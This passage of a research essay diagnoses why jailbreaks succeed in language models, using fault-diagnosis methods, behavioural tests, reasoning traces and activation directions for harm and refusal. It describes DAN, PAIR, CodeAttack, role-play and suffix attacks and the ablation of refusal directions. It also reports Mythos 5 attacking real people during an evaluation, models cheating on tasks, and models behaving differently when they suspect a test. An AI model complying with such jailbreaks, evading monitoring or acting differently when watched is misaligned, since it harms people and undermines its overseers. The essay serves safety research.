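Software debugging partly answers the objection. A program with a bug runs as written, and it may never have worked, but Orvalho and colleagues can still diagnose it. They translate the program into logic, treat each statement as a component that might be wrong, and compare the result with the tests' expected output. Similarly, a jailbreak can be a fault because the model departs from what its developers wanted, even if nothing in it has broken.

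But a network doesn't come divided into stages the way a program comes divided into statements. Its weights describe every calculation exactly, and the network carries out all of them correctly during a jailbreak. We lack an account of what each calculation is supposed to do.

Researchers may be able to learn such an account from data. Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues do this for industrial plants in *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026). They use readings from normal operation to learn a graph of which measurements influence which others. When some readings become abnormal, they trace the paths that lead to those readings, treat the influences along the paths as conflicts, and compute the minimal hitting sets. They then rank these diagnoses by how much each influence seems to have changed.

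In one simulated fault at a chemical plant, the top diagnosis was the influence of cooling-water flow on reactor temperature, which fits the actual fault, a sticking cooling valve. The evidence for the diagnoses is three case studies, which the researchers judged by whether the results made physical sense. The method assumes that the sensors work and that faults are strong and persistent. It shows that hitting sets can work with a learned description. However, engineers can check a learned graph of a plant against a diagram of its pipes and valves, and researchers have no comparable diagram for a language model.

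A diagnosis may also fail to reveal a mistake in the stage model. Under the one-way rules, a faulty stage may do anything, so any observation is consistent with all three stages being faulty. Reiter showed that a diagnosis exists whenever the description and the observations are consistent with each other. With these rules they always are, so even a completely wrong stage model will produce a diagnosis. If most attacks seem to require faults in two or three stages, the stage model may be wrong.

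A better test uses prompts on which every stage should be working, such as plain harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. For these, researchers can assume that no stage is faulty and use the stricter rules, such as $h \leftrightarrow r$. *h* should be present for the harmful requests and absent for the harmless ones. Forcing *h* off should stop the refusals, and forcing it on should make the model refuse harmless requests.

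If one of these predictions fails, researchers can't attribute the failure to a faulty stage, because they have already assumed that every stage works. De Kleer and colleagues call this an empty conflict, and it means no diagnosis exists. Assuming the measurements and interventions are sound, the stage model must be wrong. If the language model still refused a harmful request with *h* forced off, that would suggest another route to refusal, such as the word trigger. Researchers need the stricter rules to detect this, because the one-way rule $h \rightarrow r$ makes no prediction when *h* is absent.

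Passing these tests supports the stage model on ordinary requests, but an attack might affect the output through a route that ordinary requests don't use. For example, the instruction to begin with an eager phrase might affect the output without passing through *h* or *r*. Researchers therefore also need to test the suspected stage on the jailbreak prompt. If the diagnosis is {*V*}, restoring *r* on that prompt should bring back the refusal.

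## Behavioural tests that need no access to the model's internals

Most people who test a commercial model have only black-box access. They know whether the request is harmful and whether the output refuses it, but they have to infer *h* (recognition of the harm) and *r* (commitment to refusing) from other things the model writes. Researchers have used versions of all five tests below, but the order and the conclusions about stages follow from the stage model, not from any published source.

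### Confirming that a stage failed

There is nothing to diagnose unless the model refuses the plain request, answers the jailbreak, and gives an answer that is actually harmful.

Models often answer harmful requests that researchers expect them to refuse, even without a jailbreak. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested four open models on two standard sets of harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the requests, depending on the model and the set. To study how role-play reverses a refusal, they kept only the requests that the model had refused when asked plainly.

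The jailbreak should also be the only difference between the plain prompt and the jailbreak prompt. For three of the four models in their main comparison, the plain prompts came with a standard system message and the role-play prompts did not. The missing message may explain some of the drop in refusals.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers to jailbreak prompts under five labels. A rejective answer is a refusal, an irrelevant one is about something else, an unhelpful one stays on the subject but is too vague to use, and an incorrect one gives instructions that wouldn't work. Any other answer counts as successful. The paper's tool, FJAR, applies the labels in this order and compares each answer with a reference listing the topics and steps that a full answer would need.

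They tried five attacks on four older models, using 200 harmful requests, and had five graduate students judge the answers by majority vote. The crudest automated method, which looks for stock refusal phrases, gave a 94% success rate for one code-based attack on Vicuna-7B, compared with 2% from the students. A widely used GPT-4 judge overestimated success by 27 percentage points on average, while FJAR came within 3.5 points of the students for every attack and model. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports an automated judge marking a clear refusal as unsafe.

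When diagnosing a jailbreak, researchers can treat a successful answer as compliance. They can usually treat an incorrect answer the same way, because the model was probably trying to help, though it could also have refused quietly by giving bad instructions on purpose. They should set irrelevant answers aside, because the model may not have understood the request. They need to read unhelpful answers by hand, because a model can be vague either because it is weak or because it is avoiding the harm.

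The labels don't identify a stage. Liu and colleagues define a rejective answer as one where the model identified the malicious intent, and an irrelevant answer as one where it didn't, but they tested neither claim. A model can refuse without identifying the intent, or identify it and still give an irrelevant answer. So a confirmed jailbreak could be explained by any of {*B*}, {*V*} and {*P*}. The refusal of the plain request doesn't rule out any of them, since faults are specific to a prompt.

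### Asking for a harm judgement

Next, the researcher asks the model, in a fresh conversation, whether answering the jailbreak prompt would be harmful. They quote the prompt and tell the model to judge it rather than follow it.

If the model calls the prompt harmless, *B* is the most likely explanation, because the disguise works even when the model is looking for harm. If the model calls it harmful, it can recognise the harm in this wording, and {*V*} and {*P*} become more likely. *B* is still possible, though, because the question tells the model to look for harm, and it may not have done so while answering the jailbreak.

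The model may also call anything that resembles a jailbreak harmful. To check, the researcher can put a harmless request inside the same jailbreak and ask again. If the model calls that harmful too, its answer is based on the jailbreak rather than the request inside it.

A model's judgement when asked can differ sharply from its behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It might have recognised the harm and attacked anyway, or it might not have considered the harm until asked. Nobody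 had jailbroken the model, but a jailbreak could produce the same gap between judgement and behaviour.

In a variant of this test, the model judges its own draft answer. Cao and colleagues argue that a jailbreak can hide the harm in a request, but that the harm is often easier to see once the model starts to answer. They trained models to summarise their intended answer and check the summary against safety policies before answering or refusing. If a model misses the harm in a request but catches it in the draft, the disguise caused the miss, since the model can recognise harm on that subject.

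Cao and colleagues measured how often a model they had fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B wrote a harmful draft and then judged it safe:

| Prompts | Harmful draft judged safe, as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request until it works) | 7.99% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 1.28% |
| Nested fiction | 0.32% |
| Average | 2.40% |

The PAIR prompts in this comparison had been tuned against GPT-4o-mini, so the attacker hadn't adapted them to the model under test.

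These percentages overstate the check's reliability because they include prompts whose drafts were harmless. In a separate analysis, drafts written in response to PAIR prompts had an average safety score of 0.78 out of 1. If that means roughly a fifth of them were harmful, the check missed more than a third of the harmful drafts. This estimate is rough because a different automated judge produced the scores. Cao and colleagues also give an example of a missed draft that might look safe even to a human.

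The results apply to the trained model, not to the Llama model it came from. Cao and colleagues trained it on about 80,000 examples, in which the harmful drafts came from a model without safety alignment and the checks identified the policy each draft broke. The model learned to write harmful drafts, recognise them and then refuse, which could change all three stages. The share of PAIR prompts it answered safely rose from 35% to 90%. When the team added a reward for safe drafts, the average draft score rose above 0.99, so the model had mostly stopped writing the drafts that the check was meant to catch.

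A researcher could ask the original model, without any extra training, to draft an answer and then check it. But if the model approved a harmful draft, it might have done so because it didn't know the safety policies well enough, which Cao and colleagues give as one reason prompting alone works poorly.

### Comparing matched harmful and harmless requests

A jailbreak might make the model comply with harmful requests in particular, or it might change how the model treats every request. To find out which, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. Researchers can then send both requests with and without the jailbreak.

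The plain pair tests whether the stage model fits. If the model refuses both requests, it may be reacting to the topic or to certain words. Cao and colleagues found that STAIR-DPO, a safety-trained model, refused to explain how to kill the lights in a room. If a word trigger caused this, a diagnosis of {*V*} would be unreliable, because the stage model does not include word triggers.

The pair inside the jailbreak gives evidence about recognition:

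| Harmful request | Harmless partner | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Answered with warnings or hedging | Answered without them | The model still registers the harm at some point, so *V* or *P* is more likely |
| Answered | Answered in the same way | Any of the three stages may have failed |
| Refused | Refused | The jailbreak's wording triggers refusals |
| Answered | Refused | Chance, a bad partner request or a grading error |

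The first row comes closest to ruling out a failure of *B*. But the model might recognise the harm only after writing part of the answer, in which case *B* still failed when the model read the request. The second row is weak evidence, because a model can recognise harm without showing it in its answer.

The test requires partners that are harmless but otherwise close to the harmful requests. Chowdhury and colleagues found that one of their partners was still harmful and another was garbled. Removing both pairs changed none of the effects they rechecked by more than 0.81 percentage points, but nobody independently validated the remaining partners. Even a well-written partner differs from the harmful request in small ways, so a researcher needs many pairs before attributing a difference in the model's responses to harmfulness.

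### Removing parts of the prompt

If a jailbreak has several parts, a researcher can remove them to find out which ones matter. Software engineers do this systematically with delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999. It starts with an input that makes a program fail and keeps cutting pieces until removing any single remaining piece makes the failure disappear.

Suppose a jailbreak surrounds a request with eight parts, and the model complies only if parts 3 and 6 are both present. The researcher keeps the request in every test and tries it first with parts 1–4, then with parts 5–8. The model refuses both times, so the researcher divides the parts into four pairs. No pair works alone, but the model still complies without parts 1 and 2, so the researcher discards them. The researcher then discards parts 7 and 8, then 4, then 5, because the model complies without them too. Removing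 either 3 or 6 now makes the model refuse, so the search stops.

Adding the parts to the plain request one at a time would have found nothing, because neither part 3 nor part 6 works alone. Removing parts one at a time from the full prompt fails when either of two parts is enough, because removing one has no effect and both seem irrelevant. Delta debugging would keep one of them without showing that the other also works. With only a few parts, it is better to try every combination. Chowdhury and colleagues did this with three parts of a role-play prompt and found that the effect of each part depended on the others. Ten parts would give 1,024 combinations, so a search would be more practical.

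Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, separated the character in a role-play prompt from the scene around it, and found that role-play can make Qwen3-32b safer or less safe, depending on the character. They paired 80 characters, from heroes to villains, with five harmful tasks each. Without a character to play, the model complied with 57.9% of the tasks. Playing a villain raised compliance to 89.9%, and then rewriting the task as an immersive scene brought it to 86.0%. Playing a hero lowered compliance to 40.0%, and adding the scene lowered it further, to 16.0%. The tasks don't explain this gap, because without a character the model complied with 60% of both the heroes' tasks and the villains' tasks.

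Removing parts of the prompt shows which words matter. To find out which stage they affect, the researcher can also repeat the harm judgement on each shortened prompt. If cutting a part restores both the harm judgement and the refusal, *B* is the most likely stage. If the model already judged the full prompt harmful and the cut changes only whether it refuses, *V* or *P* is more likely.

Cutting text can leave a prompt that makes no sense, and the model's reply may then be off-topic. Delta debugging has a third outcome, "unresolved", for such cases, and researchers should use it instead of counting the reply as a refusal. Models also answer partly at random, so researchers need to run each version several times and decide how often the model must comply for the jailbreak to count as working. The search finds one set of parts that can't shrink further, and making the cuts in a different order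 might find another.

### Reading the stated reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a thinking trace, before they answer. If a model writes in its trace that a request is dangerous but then complies, this suggests that its beliefs (*B*) were correct and its values (*V*) or planning (*P*) failed. If it concludes in the trace that it should refuse but complies anyway, *P* most likely failed. A trace with no mention of harm is little evidence either way, because a model doesn't have to write down everything it represents.

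Qin and colleagues used traces to study role-play jailbreaks on four models. They had GPT-4o-mini check each trace for signs that the model recognised a risk and for any of eight kinds of excuse, which they took from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of how people justify harmful acts. By far the most common excuse, that the model had to comply to stay true to its character, appeared in 90% to 94% of the villain cases for three of the models.

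In those villain cases, the models recognised a risk in their traces 54% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. These figures include cases where the model refused. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate, and it complied only 4.0% of the time.

Qin and colleagues also report that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the model identified the harm in its trace and then justified complying. Their more detailed results don't support a figure that high. DeepSeek-v3.2 recognised a risk in 63.6% of traces and complied in 83.8% of answers, so it did both in between 47.4% and 63.6% of cases. The same calculation across all four models shows that they recognised a risk in between half and three quarters of the successful jailbreaks.

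That still leaves many cases in which a model acknowledged the danger and went ahead. The traces usually argued for complying, which fits a failure in *V* better than one in *P*. However, even without a character, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-32b complied with about half of the tasks, so many of these cases may not be jailbreaks by the standard of the first test.

Qin and colleagues then trained a model to reject the excuse about staying in character, which cut its compliance on new cases from 25.8% to 8.6%. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a comparison model trained on general safety reasoning complied less, at 5.0%.

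### Whether stated reasoning reflects the computation

These conclusions all assume that the trace is related to how the model reached its answer. To test this, Qin and colleagues asked a judge to predict from the traces alone whether the model would comply. The judge was right 93.5% of the time. They take this as a sign that the traces are more than explanations made up afterwards. But if the model's compliance was already determined before it wrote the trace, the trace could predict the answer just as well.

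*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that researchers could tell from the start of a reasoning model's trace whether the model would refuse or comply. Passages in which the model seemed to weigh safety had only a limited influence on the final response. An excuse in the trace may therefore describe a choice the model had already made.

The trace and the answer can also disagree. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes cases where the reasoning was less safe than the answer. Asked about a kidnapping, one small model worked through possible methods in its trace but discouraged the crime in its answer. A researcher who read only the trace would have recorded a failure that did not appear in the answer.

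*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an argument that reasoning traces can help people monitor a model even if they don't match its internal computation, as long as they correlate with what the model does. So if a model acknowledges a risk in its trace, that is decent evidence that it registered the harm, but the reason it gives for complying is much weaker evidence of why it complied.

Even this limited use may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. This affects more than jailbreak research, because developers commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning.

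The Mythos 5 investigation shows how stated reasoning can mislead a diagnosis. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated, so someone reading the trace would probably conclude that *B* had failed. But when asked directly, the model would often say that the attack would harm real people, which would suggest a failure of *V* or *P* instead. When the two tests disagree like this, neither is enough to settle the diagnosis.

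### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would with real users. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

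Believing that it is being tested could make a model behave better or worse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line only reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns cheating, not jailbreaks. Mythos 5, by contrast, used the idea that it was in a simulation to justify an attack.

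Either effect could distort a diagnosis. A model that behaves better under test may refuse a jailbreak in the laboratory but comply when a real user tries it, so the researcher never sees the failure. If a model complies because it believes the test isn't real, the researcher may mistake this for a failure to recognise harm.

Some of the five tests also look more artificial than others. A direct question about whether a prompt is harmful probably looks more like a test than the jailbreak does. If suspicion makes the model more cautious, it will call the prompt harmful when asked but still comply with the jailbreak. The researcher would then attribute the jailbreak's success to *V* or *P* too often.

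Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use by repeating each test with and without a line identifying it as a test, and by using prompts that resemble what real users write. If the results change, the diagnosis may apply only to the setting they tested. If they don't change, the model may be consistent, or it may have treated both versions as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

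## Reading harm recognition and refusal inside the model

When a model's weights are public, researchers can look for *h* (recognition of the harm) and *r* (commitment to refusing) in its activations instead of inferring them from what it writes. Reading both would separate {*B*}, {*V*} and {*P*}, as long as the readings really measure *h* and *r*. There is fairly good evidence that the harm reading measures recognition, but it is less certain that the refusal reading measures commitment.

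### Extracting a direction and reading a prompt

Difference of means is the standard name for the method introduced earlier, which subtracts one group's average residual-stream vector from another's. For a set of prompts $D^+$ with some property, such as harmfulness, and a set $D^-$ without it, the averages and the direction at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ are

$$\mu^{\pm} = \frac{1}{|D^{\pm}|}\sum_{p \in D^{\pm}} x_{\ell,t}(p), \qquad \phi = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert},$$

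where $x_{\ell,t}(p)$ is the model's vector on prompt $p$ (written *x* because *h* now stands for recognition).

To read a new prompt, the researcher computes the projection $\phi^\top x$. Many papers instead report the cosine, $\phi^\top x / \lVert x \rVert$, which runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the length of $x$. For $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have projections of 5 and 10, but both have a cosine of 1.

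The stage model requires yes-or-no readings, so the researcher also needs a cut-off. A natural choice is the midpoint between the two sets' average projections, which assigns each prompt to the set whose average vector is nearer. Plain prompts mostly fall clearly on one side. A jailbreak can fall in between, and it is safer to record that reading as unclear than to base a diagnosis on it.

A direction reflects every difference between the two sets of prompts, including unintended ones. If the harmful prompts are blunt commands and the harmless ones are chatty questions, the direction will partly track bluntness. Matched pairs, like the ones Chowdhury and colleagues wrote for their role-play tests, would reduce these unintended differences.

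Harm and refusal are harder to separate, because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, contrasts refused prompts with non-refused ones. This contrast targets refusal more directly, but it still mixes refusal with harm if most of the refused prompts are also harmful. The study took its readings at the last token of the prompt for Qwen3-8B and at the fifth from the end for Llama-3.1-8B, so a position that suits one model may not suit another.

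### How a direction differs from a trained probe

A probe is a classifier trained on the same vectors. The simplest kind, logistic regression, learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and gives the probability of the property as $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The weights also define a direction, but it can be very different from $\phi$.

Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 2 on average in one coordinate and by 1 in another. Within each group, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and the second only 0.5. The difference of means points along (2, 1), mostly along the first coordinate. If the coordinates vary independently and follow bell curves, the best linear probe divides each gap by that coordinate's variance, which gives (0.5, 4), almost entirely along the second coordinate. The probe classifies 87% of prompts correctly,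 compared with 73% for the difference of means.

A probe is often a better detector than the difference of means, but it may rely on information that the model doesn't use. The difference of means is easier to interpret when researchers steer the model, because adding $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ moves the average harmless vector exactly onto the average harmful one. With either method, researchers need a steering experiment to show that the model uses what they have found.

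### The single refusal direction

Difference of means became a standard tool for studying refusal after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied it to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and at each template token after the user's message. They then kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

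Removing this direction from the residual stream at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, claiming that yoga could be dangerous.

That reply suggests that the direction may carry information about harm as well as refusal. Arditi and colleagues call it a refusal direction because of what it does, but acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger". A researcher with only this reading couldn't tell whether a jailbreak had hidden the harm or blocked the commitment.

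Their experiment with an optimised suffix has the same limit. They took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refused and ran each one by itself, with the optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal signal at the last token stayed high with the random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the optimised one. In the stage model, if the model complies and *r* is absent, *B* and *V* can't both be working, so the minimal diagnoses are {*B*} and {*V*}.

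Arditi and colleagues also looked at the eight attention heads (the units that bring in information from other tokens) that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but with the optimised suffix they attended to the suffix instead. If the harm signal was still present at the instruction's tokens and the heads no longer read it, the link from *h* to *r* had failed, which is {*V*}. Earlier work they cite, in which suffixes left the model's representation of harmfulness mostly intact, would support this reading. But their own analysis covers one suffix on one small model, and they didn't measure harm separately.

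Later research found more than one direction that can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of them, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ, with safety refusals resembling one another more than they resemble refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off, in which refusing more bad requests also meant refusing more good ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all the kinds of refusal, plus others that shape the style of each.

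These findings support Barez and colleagues' warning that a known refusal direction may not be the only one. A high reading along the known direction is therefore better evidence for a diagnosis than a low one.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to measure a model's recognition of harm separately from its refusal. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow the user's message. This suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens, after the model has read the whole request. They therefore compared two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the entire prompt.

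Zhao and colleagues found the average vector at each position for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. Harm and refusal coincide in these two groups, so they also tested the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. None of the requests used a jailbreak. At the last instruction token, the mistakes grouped by harm, so accepted harmful requests were near refused harmful ones. At the last token of the prompt, they grouped by behaviour, so accepted harmful requests were near accepted harmless ones. When the researchers tried neighbouring tokens, only the last instruction token grouped both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

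Another possible explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt is that, between the two positions, the model reconsidered the harm and misjudged it. The later vector would then still represent harm. To rule this out, the researchers extracted a direction at each position and tested what each one does.

In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions are close to perpendicular, with a cosine of only about 0.1. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show which one was added. In a task designed to distinguish them, recognising harm and producing a refusal word call for opposite answers. The prompt describes the user's request and asks whether it could cause harm, and the model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not.

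| Request | Usual answer | After steering on harm | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (harm added) | No |
| Harmful, such as making a bomb | Certainly | No (harm subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement in both rows. For the refusal direction, the harmless row is weak evidence because the model would have said "No" anyway. The harmful row is more useful because adding the refusal direction should have made "Certainly" more likely if that direction represented harm. Instead, it pushed the model to the wrong answer.

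This supports using the first direction to read *h*, but raises a doubt about using the second to read *r*. A commenter on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that a model answering "No" to a question isn't declining to answer it. The authors replied that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by drawing out words that express refusal. If so, a high reading may show only that such words have become more likely, not that the model has committed to refusing.

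### Jailbreaks and fine-tuning that leave the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts by which group each one was closer to at each position. They call these scores the model's beliefs about harmfulness and refusal, which correspond to *h* and *r* here. The refusal score was generally negative across the jailbreaks, but the harm score stayed high for some kinds. The stage model gives {*V*} when *h* is present and *r* is absent.

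The clearest figures are for persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that flags a prompt when its vector lies nearer to the harmful group. They report that it flagged 75% of these prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, flagged 17.8%. So in about three quarters of cases the model's own activations marked the request as harmful, and the attack must have worked in some other way. For the rest, *h* was absent by this measure and the diagnosis is {*B*}, although the detector may have misclassified some of them.

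Other attacks seem to hide the harm from the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that the most effective jailbreaks it studied substantially lowered the model's perception of how harmful the prompt was, though the reduction was much smaller for some types of jailbreak. Both studies report differences between attacks, but their findings differ on which kind of failure is typical.

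Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and the harm signal hardly changed. That makes sense if the signal comes partly from pretraining. The exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo* traces harmfulness directions through the training of OLMo, an open model. It finds that directions from late in pretraining already steer the finished chat model a little, though directions from after pretraining steer it much more.

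The refusal signal is more puzzling. On their project page, Zhao and colleagues say that fine-tuning also had little effect on the refusal score, even though it reversed the model's behaviour. If both readings stay high while the model complies, the stage model implies {*P*}, a model that commits to refusing but then complies. It seems more likely that the fine-tuning changed the commitment in a way the refusal score doesn't capture.

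### Four directions and three attack signatures

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in three attacks. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to extract the harm and refusal directions at much the same positions as Zhao and colleagues. They then added a pair of directions from the model's answers, averaging the vectors over the first 32 tokens of each answer:

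$$\phi_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \mu_{\text{harmful answers}} - \mu_{\text{harmless answers}}, \qquad \phi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \mu_{\text{refusals}} - \mu_{\text{harmful answers}}.$$

How well these directions separate depends on the layer. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, all four overlap too heavily for a reading to distinguish harm from refusal. By layer 27, the harm directions from the prompt and the answer still point roughly the same way, as do the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal are much closer to perpendicular. In the answer, for example, the cosine between them falls from 0.45 to 0.27. With a cosine of 0.45, a vector of length 10 along the harm direction would still score 4.5 for refusal.

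At layer 27, ordinary harmful prompts score high on both prompt directions and harmless prompts on neither. Chua and colleagues compared these with successful prompts from three attacks. DAN casts the model as a character without restrictions, PAIR has another model rewrite the request, and CodeAttack disguises it as a programming task. Chua and colleagues report only the readings. Applying the one-way stage rules to them gives the diagnoses:

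| Attack | *h* | *r* | Minimal conflicts | Minimal diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Absent | {*V*} | {*V*} |
| PAIR | Absent | Present | {*B*}, {*P*} | {*B*, *P*} |
| CodeAttack | Absent | Absent | {*B*} | {*B*} |

With DAN, the model has a harm signal but no refusal signal. With CodeAttack, the model's activations look much like those for a harmless prompt, which is enough to explain the missing refusal signal. With PAIR, the harm signal is absent even though the request is harmful, so the model's beliefs must have failed. The refusal signal is present but the model complies anyway, so its planning must have failed too.

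These readings are averages over many prompts, but a diagnosis applies to a single prompt. Suppose half the prompts from an attack score 0.2 for harm and 0.4 for refusal, and the other half score −0.6 for harm and 0 for refusal. With a cut-off of 0.1 on both scales, the diagnosis is {*P*} for the first half and {*B*} for the second. The averages are −0.2 for harm and 0.2 for refusal, which would give {*B*, *P*}, the wrong diagnosis for every prompt.

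The signatures also change between models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, CodeAttack again looks harmless, but DAN and PAIR both have moderate or high scores on harm and refusal. If those scores count as present, both attacks give {*P*} on Qwen, while on Llama DAN gives {*V*} and PAIR gives {*B*, *P*}. So a diagnosis of the DAN attack means little unless the model is specified.

### PAIR and the meaning of the refusal signal

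PAIR's signature on Llama is hard to explain. In the stage model, recognition causes commitment, which causes refusal, but here the commitment appears without recognition and doesn't lead to refusal. The one-way rules don't count this as a fault in *V*. Under the stricter rule $h \leftrightarrow r$, *V* would be faulty too, and the attack would have broken all three stages.

There may be two faults. The rewriting might hide the harm while something else in the prompt, perhaps a sensitive topic, triggers a refusal that the model then fails to carry out. Alternatively, the refusal direction may not measure whether the model has committed to refusing. Zhao and colleagues' experiment already suggested that the direction may track refusal words, and it is easier to believe that PAIR makes such words somewhat more likely than that the model decides to refuse and then answers in full. If so, *r*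 is unknown for PAIR, and the only established fault is in *B*.

The signature also fits poorly with one of the main findings Chua and colleagues list, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. In their own measurements, PAIR activates that direction. In their abstract, they claim more cautiously that attacks suppress either harm or refusal.

Even PAIR's harm reading needs some caution. On both models, PAIR prompts score below harmless ones for harm at nearly every layer. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions. But some of the largest gaps appear in the first few layers, where the vector at a token holds little information beyond the token's identity. Part of the low score may come from how the rewritten prompts end, for instance in a question mark rather than a full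 stop. Comparing them with matched harmless requests rewritten in the same way would show how much of the score comes from wording.

### Harm recognised again during the answer

The harm signal returns once the model starts to answer. In answers to DAN and PAIR prompts, the harm and refusal readings were both high, close to those for ordinary harmful prompts. Answers to CodeAttack prompts had a weaker harm signal but were still distinct from harmless answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, even when it missed the harm in the request, but that the refusal signal then comes too late to change the answer.

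This means the diagnosis can change partway through a run. While the model reads a DAN prompt, the fault on Llama is in *V*. During the answer *h* and *r* are both present and the model continues, so the fault is in *P*. A temporal diagnosis can record both. (In reasoning models the refusal signal can also collapse just before the answer, a drop called the refusal cliff.)

The evidence for this late recognition has two weaknesses. First, the harm direction comes from comparing harmful answers with harmless ones on other subjects, such as books on Roman history, so a harmful answer would probably score high even if the direction tracked only the subject. Second, the comparison uses the token at which each kind of answer scored highest, because different attacks express harm at different points, and picking the peak makes any signal look stronger. This may also help explain why answers that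 comply have high refusal readings, which is odd because harmful answers should, by construction, score lower on the refusal direction than refusals do.

### Coupling the two signals as a repair

The diagnoses imply that if an attack leaves *h* present but *r* absent, training the model to link the two should stop it. If *h* is also absent, there is no *h* to link to *r*. Chua and colleagues built such a repair, also called HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). They fine-tuned each model so that harmful inputs activate both directions and harmless inputs activate neither, in the prompt and in the answer. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals and a penalty for changing how the model responds to harmless requests.

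| Attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |

The average attack success score fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. An automated judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and Chua and colleagues rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1, so the score isn't the share of attacks that worked. An attack that drew only vague answers with a warning, each rated 2, would still score 0.25.

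CodeAttack fell by less than a fifth on both models, as {*B*} predicts. But in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, it fell from 0.688 to 0.242, perhaps because a larger model detects more of the harm hidden in code. Chua and colleagues didn't include DAN in this test, so the prediction for it remains open.

PAIR again fits poorly with the idea that *r* measures commitment to refusing. If it did, Llama would already have been committed to refusing under PAIR, and the repair would have had to fix both recognition and execution to stop the attack. Yet PAIR's score fell by almost 90% after the repair. The training might have fixed both, but the result is simpler to explain if the model had never committed to refusing.

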